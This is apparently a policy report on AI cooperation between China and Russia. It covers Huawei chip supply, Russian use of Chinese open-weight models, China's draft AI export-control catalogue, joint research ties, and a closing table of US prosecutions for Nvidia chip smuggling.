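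Russia does not appear among these markets, and there is no public record of Ascend chips being sold to a Russian buyer. Tom's Hardware says that Sberbank already uses some "Chinese alternatives" to Western processors, but does not name them. A small or secret sale is quite possible, because Chinese companies have disguised shipments to Russia before.

Huawei can evidently spare some chips for foreign buyers, and if it is avoiding Russia, the reason may be commercial rather than political. A South Korean company can buy from Nvidia, so Huawei has to compete for its business now or risk losing it for years. Sberbank can't legally buy from Nvidia, so it will still want Huawei's chips in 2028 and will probably have to accept worse terms. Huawei therefore has a reason to supply South Korean customers first.

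The evidence therefore suggests that price and software are unlikely to be the main reasons for the lack of a large deal. Scarcity is the best-documented explanation and could account for it on its own. Fear of sanctions and reluctance in Beijing are also plausible, but their effects would look the same as scarcity's while the shortage lasts. Nobody outside the talks can say whether Huawei would have agreed to sell if it had had plenty of chips.

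Huawei's overseas cloud service may test China's willingness to supply Russia sooner, and better, than the end of the chip shortage would. On 30 November Huawei Cloud began renting out its Ascend 950 clusters to customers outside China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei designed the service to keep a training run going for 40 days and to recover within ten minutes of a failure, so it could be useful for training models as well as running chatbots. Under Putin's new decree, Sberbank could seek permission to use it. If Huawei turns Sberbank away while renting clusters to Malaysian and Brazilian firms, the shortage will look like a poor excuse for not supplying Russia. If Sberbank can rent them like anyone else, then neither sanctions nor Beijing was much of an obstacle, and Russia will have access to Chinese chips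 that Huawei can switch off at any time.

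## AI models: what China publishes and what it plans to keep

Russia has no publicly known supply of Chinese AI chips, but its companies use Chinese AI models on a large scale. MTS, a Russian telecoms company with a cloud business, said its customers used 400 billion tokens from Chinese models in the first half of 2026, 11 times as many as in all of 2025 (The Moscow Times, *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges*, 2026). A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

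Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 261.1 billion of these tokens, Chinese company Z.AI's GLM models for 91.2 billion, and Moonshot's Kimi models for 81.4 billion. These add up to about 434 billion, which is more than MTS's total, so at least one of the figures is inaccurate.

Yandex, Russia's main search company, reported 597 billion tokens on its AI platform in the same half-year, 18 times as many as a year earlier, according to Kommersant. Yandex's own models accounted for 54% of the tokens, Qwen for 21.2% and the Chinese lab DeepSeek for 13.5%. Qwen and DeepSeek together come to about 207 billion tokens. A third provider, Cloud.ru, reported an 18-fold increase in use but gave no totals. These figures exclude companies that run Chinese models on their own servers, so actual use is higher.

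The growth rates are less impressive than they look. MTS started from only about 36 billion tokens in 2025. An 11-fold rise in tokens also doesn't mean 11 times as many users, because an AI agent working through a long task can use far more tokens than a person asking a chatbot a question.

Running models also takes much less computing than training them. A rough rule is that a model needs two operations per token for each parameter it uses, and large Chinese models use only some of their parameters on any one token. If they used 50 billion on average, the sum for MTS would be:

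400 billion tokens × 2 × 50 billion parameters = 4 × 10^22 operations

The training run that Sberbank would need about 43,000 Huawei chips for takes 10^26 operations, or 2,500 times as many. Chips run well below their peak speed when they serve customers, so MTS needs more hardware than this calculation suggests, but the gap is still very large. Russia can evidently run Chinese models for many customers, but we can infer almost nothing from that about whether it could train one.

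### From download to working system

A company can download an open-weight model from a public site such as Hugging Face without a contract with the developer. It then loads the model onto its chips, often after rounding the weights to fewer digits to save memory. Even after rounding, Kimi K3 needs ten of Huawei's best chips, but many Chinese developers also publish smaller models that fit on one or two.

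Next, the company can adapt the model. The cheapest way is to give it access to the company's documents without changing its weights. To change how the model behaves, the company can train it further on its own examples. A common method freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices alongside each large one. For example, a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns contains about 67 million numbers, while two added matrices of 8,192 × 16 and 16 × 8,192 contain about 262,000 in total, or 0.4% as many. A more ambitious team can continue training the whole model on Russian text and change its vocabulary so that Russian words take fewer tokens.

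Finally, the company runs the model on its own network, so the Chinese developer can't see the questions or switch the model off. Russian companies told Kommersant that they chose Chinese models because the models were cheap, open and able to run inside closed networks.

Companies without enough chips can rent the same models from MTS or Yandex, but this can be expensive. In November, Kommersant reported a comparison by the firm Nodul, which found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost 4,000 roubles through Yandex and 443 through foreign resellers. The weights are free to everyone, so the difference must come from the cost of running the model in Russia, taxes and profit. Scarce chips probably account for a large part of it. ComNews' *Российские компании массово перешли на китайские LLM* (2026) (roughly "Russian companies have switched en masse to Chinese language models") found that rising demand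 had made the shortage of computing power more pressing.

Some Russian developers build their own branded models on Chinese ones. Yandex says it started training YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of a Qwen model, and the online bank T-Bank built T-pro 2.0 on Qwen3. This saves them most of the cost of training a model from scratch. Iranian developers have done the same with American models. Part AI, for example, built its Persian-language Dorna models on Meta's Llama.

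### Why a download is weak evidence of partnership

The Yandex figures also include GPT-OSS, a family of open-weight models from the American company OpenAI. These models accounted for 7.5% of use, or about 45 billion tokens, even though OpenAI doesn't offer its services in Russia and isn't a partner of the Kremlin. Russian use of Qwen therefore doesn't by itself show that China is helping Russia.

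Publishing models does help Russia, though, and probably more than it helps Brazil, whose companies can also pay for the best American models. Beijing must know this, but Chinese companies would have much the same commercial reasons to publish even if doing so didn't help Russia.

A report by the Valdai Discussion Club, a Russian foreign-policy forum close to the Kremlin, suggests how Russia and China could work more closely on AI. According to Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, the report argues that China's experience of running AI on a mixture of different chips could help Russian developers get more out of their scarce hardware. In return, Russians could help Chinese AI products enter other post-Soviet markets. This is only a proposal so far, but it would be an exchange between partners, because Russia would get advice that others who download Chinese models don't.

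Russian companies still depend on China for new models. They can keep the ones they already have, but those would be outdated within a year or two if Chinese companies stopped publishing.

### The draft export list

For decades, China has had a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The commerce ministry's spokesperson explained the same day that the draft would ban the export of 14 of them and require a licence for the other 26.

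For large AI models, the draft has three tests. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through the annex item by item, gives them as follows:

- training used at least 10^26 operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- the model ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export

A model that meets any one of them needs a licence. A separate rule applies to models of any size and depends on the data used to train them. Chinese law distinguishes "core data", which matter most to national security, from less sensitive "important data". The draft bans the export of models trained on core data and then offered as a service, and requires a licence for those trained on important data.

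The tests for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, are more detailed. According to Rong Zhihui (2026) in the Chinese magazine *South Reviews*, an agent would need a licence if it could break a task into at least 20 steps, coordinate at least 60 agents at once, or choose correctly among at least 200 outside tools, with a minimum success rate for each ability. A second set of conditions covers systems that decide within 200 milliseconds, control at least ten units and beat 90% of humans at standard strategy games.

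The second set sounds like software for controlling a drone swarm. The draft would ban exports of such agents if they are mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. This ban might cover the leaked Chinese proposal to develop attack-drone swarms with Russia. But the clause may apply only to systems that China has built for its own state. China also has separate export rules for military technology, so an arms deal between the two governments might not fall under the catalogue.

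The draft would also require licences for designs of AI chips made at 14 nanometres or below, some chip-packaging methods, and the technology behind clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. But products made with the listed technologies are generally exempt, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. Huawei could therefore sell Sberbank finished Ascend chips without a licence under this catalogue, but would need one to share their design. If Sberbank bought 43,000 of the chips, Huawei might also need a licence to share the technology that makes them work as one cluster. These rules would match the theory's prediction that countries transfer finished goods before designs.

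### What the draft leaves open

The draft doesn't apply to technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. It also doesn't restrict most ways of selling AI over the internet. A company can let foreigners use even a restricted model through a website, an app or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. It can also put small versions of the model on customers' devices.

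Companies need permission to publish new open-weight models but should get it automatically, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026, roughly "China restricts or bans exports of 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power"). Past releases need no permission. The ministry promises to grant automatic licences almost as soon as a company applies. It offers the same treatment for Chinese companies' own data centres abroad, for having chips made in foreign factories and for joint research that uses foreign resources.

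One part of the announcement took effect immediately, on 16 October. Companies must now register with the ministry before they sell a listed technology to a foreigner, license it for use abroad or let it come under foreign control. They must state the recipient, country, intended use and expected price. The rule also covers deals already under way. The ministry will therefore know about a Russian deal before it goes through, although registering is not the same as getting a licence and the ministry did not say that it would refuse anyone.

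The rule has not stopped Chinese companies from publishing. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, had registered and then gone ahead with open-source releases and foreign licences. The next day, MiniMax confirmed to the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered, according to Token Runner.

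The draft's thresholds may still change. The public could comment until 15 November, and the ministries had published no final version by 28 October. Lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that some of the AI items had already changed over several months to keep up with the industry.

### Four models, three tests

The ministry has not said which models the draft would cover. Rong has applied the tests to four of them.

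| Model | Developer | Parameters | Test it meets | Weights public? | Result under the draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | Size | Yes | Exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | Over 2 trillion | Size | Yes, in its open version | Open version exempt |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Baidu | Over 2 trillion | Size | No | Licence needed to hand over a copy |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | Top-ten rank | Yes | Exempt |

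All four models meet at least one test, but only ERNIE 5.0 would need a licence, because its developer, Baidu, has kept the weights private. Baidu could still let Russians use it online without a licence, and would need one only to put a copy on someone else's servers abroad.

The test for training compute may matter less than the other two. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use. A model that used 100 billion parameters at a time and learned from 40 trillion tokens would need:

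6 × 100 billion × 40 trillion = 2.4 × 10^25 operations

That is only a quarter of the 10^26 threshold, even though such a model could have well over 2 trillion parameters in total. Later rounds of training would add to that figure, but a Chinese lab short of chips has a strong reason to build models that stay below the threshold. Many models would probably meet the size or ranking test before they reached the compute limit.

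The ranking test will also stop covering models as they age. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters that ranks eighth today might rank fifteenth next spring, and would then no longer need a licence on these grounds. The ministry also plans to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue. China would find it easier to share last year's models than this year's, much as Moscow gave China the R-2 missile after it had left Soviet service. But Moonshot publishes models close to the frontier, so China's partners don't have to settle for old ones yet.

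The exemption for public technology probably doesn't cover the know-how behind a model whose weights are published, because publishing the weights doesn't make that know-how public. Moonshot might well need a licence to teach a Russian team how to train such a model. The draft would therefore let Russian companies use and maintain Chinese models freely, but give Beijing control over whether Chinese companies help them make such models.

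### What a Russian buyer could still get

If the final catalogue resembles the draft, a Russian company that wants a frontier Chinese model will have four legal routes.

| Route | Treatment under the draft | Who holds the weights | Can China end it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Download published weights | Outside the controls | The Russian company | No |
| Use a model through an API or app | Outside the controls | The Chinese company | Yes, at once |
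| Use a model on a Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly automatic | The Chinese company, outside China | Yes, unless the host country interferes |
| Get a private copy of an unpublished model | Licence needed if it meets a test | The Russian company | No |

Downloading a model gives the buyer the most independence. If Chinese companies start keeping their best models private, an API could give Russia access to something better than the published ones, but Russian users would have to send their queries to a Chinese company. A retailer might not mind that, but the Russian defence ministry surely would, given that the FSB's internal papers call China an enemy.

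Selling API access to a strong model also exposes it to distillation, in which a customer asks it millions of questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. The weaker model picks up some of the stronger one's abilities without anyone copying the weights. Developers usually forbid this in their terms of service, but a small customer using several accounts is hard to catch. By leaving APIs uncontrolled, China accepts some of this risk in exchange for foreign revenue.

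The own-cloud route might suit both sides. A Chinese company could build a data centre in Russia, run an unpublished model there and keep the weights on its own machines. Russian data would stay in Russia, and the Chinese company could delete the weights if relations worsened. But the ministry offers automatic licences only where it considers the risks fairly controllable, and it might not see them that way if Russian security officers could enter the building at any time. The Chinese company would also have to supply its own scarce chips.

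Giving a partner a copy of an unpublished model would be the real sign of partnership, but no such transfer is publicly known. The evidence so far fits the prediction that China's partners get only its published models, on the same terms as everyone else. However, a secret transfer of a model file would be much harder to detect than a shipment of chips.

The draft makes it easier for a Chinese company to give a model to the whole world than to give it to Russia alone. A company gets an automatic licence to publish a model, but needs an official's approval to give a private copy to the Russian bank Sberbank. There is some logic to this, because publishing wins the company users in every country and gains the Chinese AI industry influence, while a private copy would win one customer and risk a leak.

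### Manus and the talks with AI companies

Rong thinks the draft was strongly influenced by what happened with Manus, a Chinese company that released a widely admired AI agent in the spring of 2025. That summer Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. In December the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion and build its technology into Meta's products.

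Chinese authorities began investigating less than two weeks after the deal became public. In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investments for security risks banned the purchase and told the companies to undo it. Manus announced in August that it had ended the arrangement and was independent again. A research institute at Fudan University in Shanghai had criticised Manus for going abroad by "taking a bath", meaning washing off its Chinese identity in Singapore before selling itself to Americans.

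Beijing stopped Manus's sale to Meta, but only after Manus's staff had moved and Meta had made its offer. The new registration rule would give Beijing earlier warning, because it applies when technology passes to a foreign owner or comes under foreign control. A company like Manus might now have to register before it moves its technology to a Singaporean parent, and it might need a licence under the final catalogue.

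The other likely influence was a series of talks with AI companies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. Officials began preparing the draft in the first half of the year, according to Yuyuan Tantian, so the talks did not start the process, but they may have been part of the consultation on it. If so, the companies seem to have got a favourable result, because the draft does not restrict online access and promises automatic licences for open releases.

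### Whom the draft is aimed at

The draft list was probably not designed mainly to hurt the United States, since Americans could still download Kimi K3 and use Chinese models online. Many commentators nevertheless see it as a move against the United States. AsiaOne places it in China's competition with Washington. Wendy Cutler, a trade specialist, took it as a sign that the US–China trade truce is fragile and warned that Washington might retaliate, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026). The Manus case supports their view, since the buyer was American and American companies are the most likely to make such offers.

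Chinese analysts talk more about losing technology to foreigners in general. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, said in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that updating the catalogue would stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced technologies. *Global Times* is a state newspaper, so one would expect it to defend the policy, but this explanation fits most of the list. Foreign competitors would want chip designs, cluster technology and methods of making solar panels.

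The ministry itself emphasises misuse. For example, it would ban the export of AI that writes and mutates malicious code, because criminals or hostile groups could use it to attack critical infrastructure. It would also require a licence for AI that helps find security flaws. AsiaOne adds that the abilities of American models such as Anthropic's Mythos have worried Beijing. The concern about misuse is probably sincere, but it can explain only some of the items. Solar cells, for example, are not dangerous, although the ministry points out that solar technology has uses in space and defence.

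Fear of losing technology seems to best explain the list as a whole, while concern about misuse seems to explain the hacking items and rivalry with Washington some of the timing. The ministry denies that the draft targets any country, region or entity, and the published thresholds support this, since they are the same for every destination. Yuyuan Tantian contrasts this uniform treatment with American rules that treat countries differently.

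Neutral rules are a disappointment for Russia because Russian buyers need the same licence as American ones. And if the rules are meant to stop leaks, Russia is a poor place to send anything secret, as the Black Moon leak of its arms contracts showed. A Chinese official would have good reason to worry that the weights of an unpublished model would leak if a Russian state company held them.

### Could licences favour partners?

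Officials will apply the rules case by case, though the rules themselves may be neutral. Applicants are already asked on the registration form where a technology is going and what the recipient will do with it. The ministry could approve a Chinese company's application to supply a Russian customer and reject the same application for an American one without changing the catalogue. It would not have this discretion over items on the banned list.

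Xinhua, the state news agency, reports that under the draft, exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization will get extra help if they serve training, technology sharing or joint rule-making. This is the draft's only explicit preference. It favours members of a Chinese-led institution rather than autocracies as such, since the founding signatories reportedly include Brazil and Indonesia as well as Russia. "Technology sharing" is undefined enough that it could cover anything from a course for programmers to the weights of a frontier model.

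China's past behaviour gives little reason to expect much favouritism towards its partners. It bans the export of its rare-earth refining technology even to them, and has kept Russian companies largely out of its advanced chip supply chains. A war over Taiwan could change that, and Beijing might then find it convenient to license an unpublished model in return for Russian help.

The new rules will at least make such a transfer easier to interpret. Until October, a Chinese AI company could sell a private copy of its model to a Russian bank without telling the ministry, and outsiders could not have known whether Beijing wanted the sale. The company must now register first, and once the catalogue takes effect, it will need a licence if the model meets one of the tests. If an unpublished Chinese frontier model later turns up on a Russian company's servers, either Beijing will have approved the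 transfer or someone will have broken Chinese law.

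## Know-how and joint AI programmes: what the partners do together

A Russian engineer can learn very little from a Chinese model's weights about how to train the next one. Russia could learn more by doing research with China, and on 30 December 2024 Putin ordered his government and Sberbank to cooperate with China on AI research and development. He put Gref and the prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, in charge and expected a progress report by April 2025, according to Global Times. Konstantinovsky (2025), in *China-Russia Relations*, adds that the two countries might publish an international journal of their findings. Neither the report nor the journal seems to have appeared in public.

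### From Putin's order to a meeting in Irkutsk

A Russian-Chinese expert council on AI held its first meeting in the Siberian city of Irkutsk on 19 and 20 September 2026, nearly 21 months after Putin's order. Sberbank had proposed the council, and two Russian ministries backed it. Officials from both countries attended, along with technology companies and research centres. They discussed links between universities and companies, common technical standards and shared approaches to developing AI.

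The Irkutsk news site SIA reported that Sberbank invited the Chinese side to its AI conference in Moscow in November and announced a joint Russian-Chinese team to prepare for a programming olympiad. Public accounts of the meeting mention no budget, permanent staff or shared computers. Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank, hoped the council would let the two sides move from discussions to real joint projects, which suggests that they had few such projects at the time.

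His colleague Alexander Vedyakhin had been more upbeat in July. He told the Chinese outlet SINA that talks had reached the stage of concrete projects in three areas, according to AI Alliance's *Russia Identifies Three Key Areas of Cooperation with China on AI* (2026):

- joint degree programmes to train AI engineers
- common approaches to the security and accountability of AI systems
- technology for cybersecurity and smart cities

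None of these involves training a large model together. Vedyakhin took the talk of Chinese restrictions on model access as proof that Russian companies had been right to build their own models from scratch, so he evidently doesn't want Sberbank to depend on a joint model. At least one Russian model, YandexGPT 5 Pro, started from Qwen's weights instead.

Older investment figures show no sign that China was building up Russian AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counted 12 private AI investment deals of known value between the two countries from 2016 to 2019. They totalled $879 million, of which $517 million was invested in 2017. From 2016 to 2021, most of the money went from Russia to China.

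### BRICS and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Putin has also looked for AI partners beyond China. Ukrainska Pravda's *Putin orders development of AI in cooperation with China* (2025) reports that on 11 December 2024 he announced an AI alliance meant to include BRICS members and other countries. The most visible BRICS activity since then has been a business forum on AI, which met for the third time in November 2026. Its organisers have collected about 80 examples of AI in use from nearly 30 countries.

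Participants at the forum also heard about one working joint project. Two AI agents, one running on Sberbank's GigaChat and the other on India's BharatGPT, carried out a cross-border transaction that included delivery, according to the BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *Sber Highlights the Role of International Cooperation in AI Development*. This is more than Irkutsk has produced so far, but Sberbank's partner was a company from India, which is a democracy.

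China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters in Shanghai, is larger and less developed. It had grown from 29 founding members in July to 38 by 9 November, when China's foreign ministry said, in remarks carried by Yicai, that China had been the first to ratify the agreement and that the organisation was still being set up. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan among the founders, but its list is incomplete, so the absence of Iran and North Korea does not show that they stayed out.

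Alex Colville, who writes the newsletter AI Under Heaven for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, notes that the first members are neither very powerful nor very advanced in AI. He thinks this suits China, which can set the agenda. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks the organisation is partly meant to get developing countries to adopt Chinese AI products. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, she says China's earlier attempts to found such bodies had little success, though she finds this offer more attractive than most. If she is right about the purpose, Russia has joined an organisation geared more towards selling Chinese AI than towards joint research.

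### Who writes papers with whom

The number of co-authored papers is the best available measure of shared research, because people who write a paper together usually pass on some skills that the paper leaves out. CSET counted 296 English-language AI papers with both Chinese and Russian authors between 2010 and 2019, about 2% of Russia's AI papers and less than 0.1% of China's.

CSET also found that American and Chinese researchers wrote nearly 129 times as many AI papers together as Chinese and Russian researchers did, and 52 times as many as American and Russian researchers did. Those ratios imply roughly these totals:

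| Countries of the co-authors | AI papers, 2010–2019 |
| --- | --- |
| United States and China | 38,000 |
| United States and Russia | 730 |
| China and Russia | 296 |

In that decade, Russians wrote about two and a half times as many AI papers with Americans as with Chinese. There were 14 times as many joint Chinese-Russian papers in 2019 as in 2010, but AI research was growing quickly everywhere. The count leaves out papers in Russian and Chinese, and it stops before the invasion of Ukraine, so it can't show whether sanctions have since pushed Russian AI researchers towards China.

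Later studies of all scientific fields suggest that Russian scientists have shifted somewhat towards non-Western partners. *Reluctant Collaborators* (Haupt, Lee and Houlette, 2023) found that joint Chinese-Russian publications increased between 2013 and 2022. Mokhnacheva (2025) used an open database of papers in *Тенденции в международном соавторстве российских ученых в 2019–2023 гг. по данным OpenAlex* (roughly "Trends in Russian scientists' international co-authorship"). Russian co-authorship with Western countries and Japan fell in every field between 2019 and 2023 but was still high, while co-authorship with an enlarged BRICS group rose in every field but was still low.

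Russia's scientific ties with Europe have also lasted better than its political ones. *Bilateral and multilateral international scientific collaboration of EU member states* (2026) reports that in 2024, Russia and the EU's newer members still appeared together on papers with authors from several countries about 2.5 times as often as expected. Large physics experiments with long author lists probably explain part of this, so the figure is weak evidence about AI.

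The United States is China's main rival in AI but still its most important research partner. American and Chinese researchers wrote 12,200 AI papers together in 2024, twice as many as in 2015, according to Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running*. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) gives a total of just over 46,000 joint papers for the past decade, with Britain and Australia a distant second and third among China's partners. The two figures are inconsistent, because annual counts rising from about 6,000 to 12,000 would add up to roughly 90,000. Definitions of an AI paper vary between databases, so ratios within one study are more reliable than totals from different studies.

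There are signs of a split between American and Chinese AI research. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI publications and describe the years from 2022 to 2025 as a "strategic bifurcation". *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) compares the links between countries in nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 with what chance would produce, and finds one group of countries forming around the United States and another around China. But many European countries have moved closer to both, and developing countries in general have moved closer only to China. The group around China therefore reflects the size of Chinese science more than a shared form of government.

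### Students, engineers and laboratories

People who work side by side learn much that does not appear in published papers. In 2020 Huawei and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, one of Russia's best technical universities, set up a joint AI laboratory. Balazs (2025) explains in *China-Russia Dual-Use Technology Cooperation* that American sanctions had led Huawei to look for new partners in Russia. Huawei gained access to good Russian mathematicians and programmers, so as much know-how may have flowed to China as from it.

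The two governments are also promoting a China-Russia Year of Education, according to China Daily's report on the October meeting between their prime ministers, *China, Russia eye ties in AI, other frontier sectors* (2026). Neither government has said how many AI students or engineers it will exchange. Sberbank's planned joint degrees could matter more in the long run than the Irkutsk council, because a student who spends two years in a good Chinese laboratory learns skills that governments can't pass on through official statements. But universities don't train frontier models, so the most valuable experience is in companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek. Beijing has become more worried about know-how leaking abroad, and under the draft export rules those companies might need a licence to teach a Russian team their methods.

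Russia may also have fewer people to send. Scientists have emigrated since 2022 and the government has cut civilian research funding, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. In 2023 Russia spent about 0.94% of its GDP on research and development, while China, whose economy is much larger, spent 2.6%.

Some Russian scientists want to go further and share computing. Kuleshov and Burnaev (2025), in *Eurasia needs an innovation corridor for artificial intelligence*, argued that China and Russia should let "every research hour and GPU cycle serve both sides". Russia has few GPUs, the kind of chip that Nvidia sells for AI, so it would benefit greatly from this arrangement, but it is harder to see what China would gain.

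Military research is the most likely place for closer cooperation to be hidden. Chinese and Russian officials discussed military uses of AI in February 2024, but Balazs notes that few details are available.

### A comparison with propaganda

Propaganda is a useful comparison because China and Russia had similar aims and methods in it well before they had much to discuss in AI. For *Comrades in Tweets?*, Gabuev and Kovachich (2021) interviewed Russian and Chinese journalists, editors, officials and experts early that year. They concluded that the two countries' online propagandists mostly worked separately. Their work looked coordinated because Chinese officials had studied and adapted Russian methods.

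Russian and Chinese state media had signed agreements, an intergovernmental subcommittee on media measured its success partly by the number of joint events, and annual forums had met since 2015. People who worked under a 2018 agreement to exchange content described it as largely symbolic. The agreement was also meant for audiences in Russia and China, so it did not involve joint campaigns abroad.

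Gabuev and Kovachich found obstacles to closer cooperation. The security services did not trust each other enough to share their plans. Russians employed by Chinese state media complained that their supervisors ignored their experience, even on how to present China to Russian readers. A joint AI laboratory could easily run into the same problems, since its engineers would have to show each other their code and agree on who was in charge.

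Coordination has increased since then. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote in August 2026 that China and Russia were increasingly synchronising their diplomacy, military activities and information campaigns. Its example is a 2025 joint statement against Golden Dome, an American missile defence plan, but agreeing on a message is much easier than running a secret campaign together. The FSB still distrusts China but has let Chinese specialists into Russian arms factories, which is better evidence that distrust prevents less cooperation than it did in 2021.

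### Three levels of coordination

A joint AI effort may mean any of three levels of cooperation. At the lowest, states take common positions in diplomacy and try to make their technical standards compatible. At the next, each state does the work it is better at and relies on its partners for the rest. At the highest, they pool money, chips and researchers to build a frontier model that they all control.

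| Level | What one would expect to see | Evidence by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common diplomacy and standards | Joint statements, shared institutions, matching technical rules | Plenty of statements; work on standards has only begun |
| Division of labour | Agreed tasks, with each side relying on the other's part | Some in weapons; only proposals for frontier AI |
| Pooled frontier project | A joint budget and team, shared chips, a jointly trained model | None in public |

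Even at the first level, each government protects its freedom to act alone. The prime ministers agreed in October to follow the development of AI together and exchange experience of regulating it. But in their communiqué they also affirmed each country's right to regulate AI under its own laws, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the Russian parliament's newspaper. In July, Putin had signed a law defining "sovereign" and "national" AI models, which suggests that Russia does not plan to merge its AI programme with a neighbour's.

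The leaked Chinese proposal for attack-drone swarms would belong to the second level, because Russia has battlefield knowledge that China lacks. Russia has no such advantage in training frontier models.

A pooled project would also be lopsided, with China providing most of the hardware and the best researchers and then sharing the result. Russia's few chips would add very little to China's own limited supply. The partners would have to decide who kept the model's weights, and whoever kept them could break the agreement by copying them. A small joint research group could exist in secret, but a training run on tens of thousands of chips would be harder to hide from suppliers and competitors.

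### A bloc or a set of bargains?

Analysts disagree about what holds these countries together. In 2024 Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Richard Fontaine, two American foreign-policy specialists, called China, Russia, Iran and North Korea an "axis of upheaval". They argued that cooperation was helping each country resist American pressure, even without a formal alliance. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission uses a similar term, "Axis of Autocracy".

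The best argument for this view is that China seems to care whether Russia loses, regardless of what China earns from trade. In July 2025 China's foreign minister reportedly told the EU's top diplomat that Beijing could not accept a Russian defeat in Ukraine, because the United States could then turn its full attention to China. A government that thinks this way may give help that an ordinary seller would not. The four countries' contributions also add up without a central plan, as when Iran's drone design, North Korea's shells and China's engines all helped Russia keep fighting.

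Others think the ties are mostly bilateral and that each side weighs what it will get. The strongest evidence for this is how hard China bargains when Russia is weak. Putin went to Beijing in May 2026 hoping for approval of Power of Siberia 2, a pipeline that would greatly increase Russian gas exports to China. He did not get it, though the two leaders signed about 40 other agreements. Lozinskaya (2026) thinks Beijing was reluctant to depend more on Russian gas, even while the war in Iran threatened China's energy supplies. Xi was reportedly also holding out for a lower price. Konstantinovsky expected China to want something in return for help with AI too, probably submarine and helicopter technology and military data.

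Both views can be right about different kinds of support. Fear of a Russian defeat gives China a reason to keep Russian arms factories supplied, and it has done so. But Russia will not lose the war because it lacks frontier AI, so the same fear gives China little reason to share it. For chips, unpublished models and know-how, the transactional view is the better guide at present. It also explains why Iran and North Korea, which have even less than Russia to trade for AI, hardly appear in these joint bodies.

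### What could change the picture

A war over Taiwan would strengthen Russia's bargaining position more than anything else. An enemy navy could cut off much of China's seaborne oil, while Russian pipelines would keep running unless someone attacked them. China might then offer Russia technology it would not sell today in return for fuel, though it would more probably send engineers or give access to models than supply scarce chips. The Power of Siberia 2 pipeline could not help unless China had agreed to it years earlier.

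A Chinese surplus of AI chips would have a smaller effect. Huawei could sell to Russia and still supply its customers at home, and China would give up less under Kuleshov and Burnaev's idea of shared computing. But a surplus would mainly increase trade. China would still have no obvious need for a Russian partner in training its models.

A large American lead might create that need if it alarmed both governments. As of July 2026, the gap did not look that alarming. Colville cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which the two best open-weight models, both Chinese, trailed the leading closed models on hacking skills by as little as four months. If the gap grew to several years, Russia's most useful contribution might be its intelligence services, which could try to steal American model weights or research. But China has capable hackers too, and might prefer not to owe Moscow a favour.

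An agreement between the United States and China would give Beijing a reason not to share its models with Moscow. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, writing for DigiChina when a US-Chinese dialogue on AI was still taking shape, thought safety might be one of the few areas where the two countries' interests were beginning to overlap. If they agreed to stop dangerous models from spreading, Beijing would have to consider how Washington would respond if it found one in Moscow. The Soviet Union faced much the same choice in 1959, when it had to decide whether to give China a prototype atomic bomb.

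## Smuggling, third countries and what export controls can achieve

A country under export controls can get advanced computing without help from a friendly government. Smugglers can bring in chips for profit, and companies can rent chips in data centres abroad, often legally. A control that stops China from selling chips to Russia may not affect either route. There is no public sign that China has sold Russia AI chips in large numbers, but prosecutors and reporters have found plenty of evidence of chip smuggling and rental.

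### Nvidia chips smuggled into China

Most of the public evidence comes from criminal cases. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five American prosecutions and describes an indictment in Taiwan. Ryan Elliott Dennis's *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (2026) gives amounts for four of the American cases.

| Case | Equipment | Transit country | Prosecutors' figure |
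| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100 chips exported, 50 H200 chips stopped | Malaysia, Thailand | $3.89 million in payments from China |
| Hao Global, Texas | H100 and H200 chips | Not given | $160 million, including attempted exports |
| Earthmade Computer, California | Servers | Malaysia | $300 million |
| Super Micro servers | Servers with B200 and H200 chips | Southeast Asia | $510 million sent on to China |
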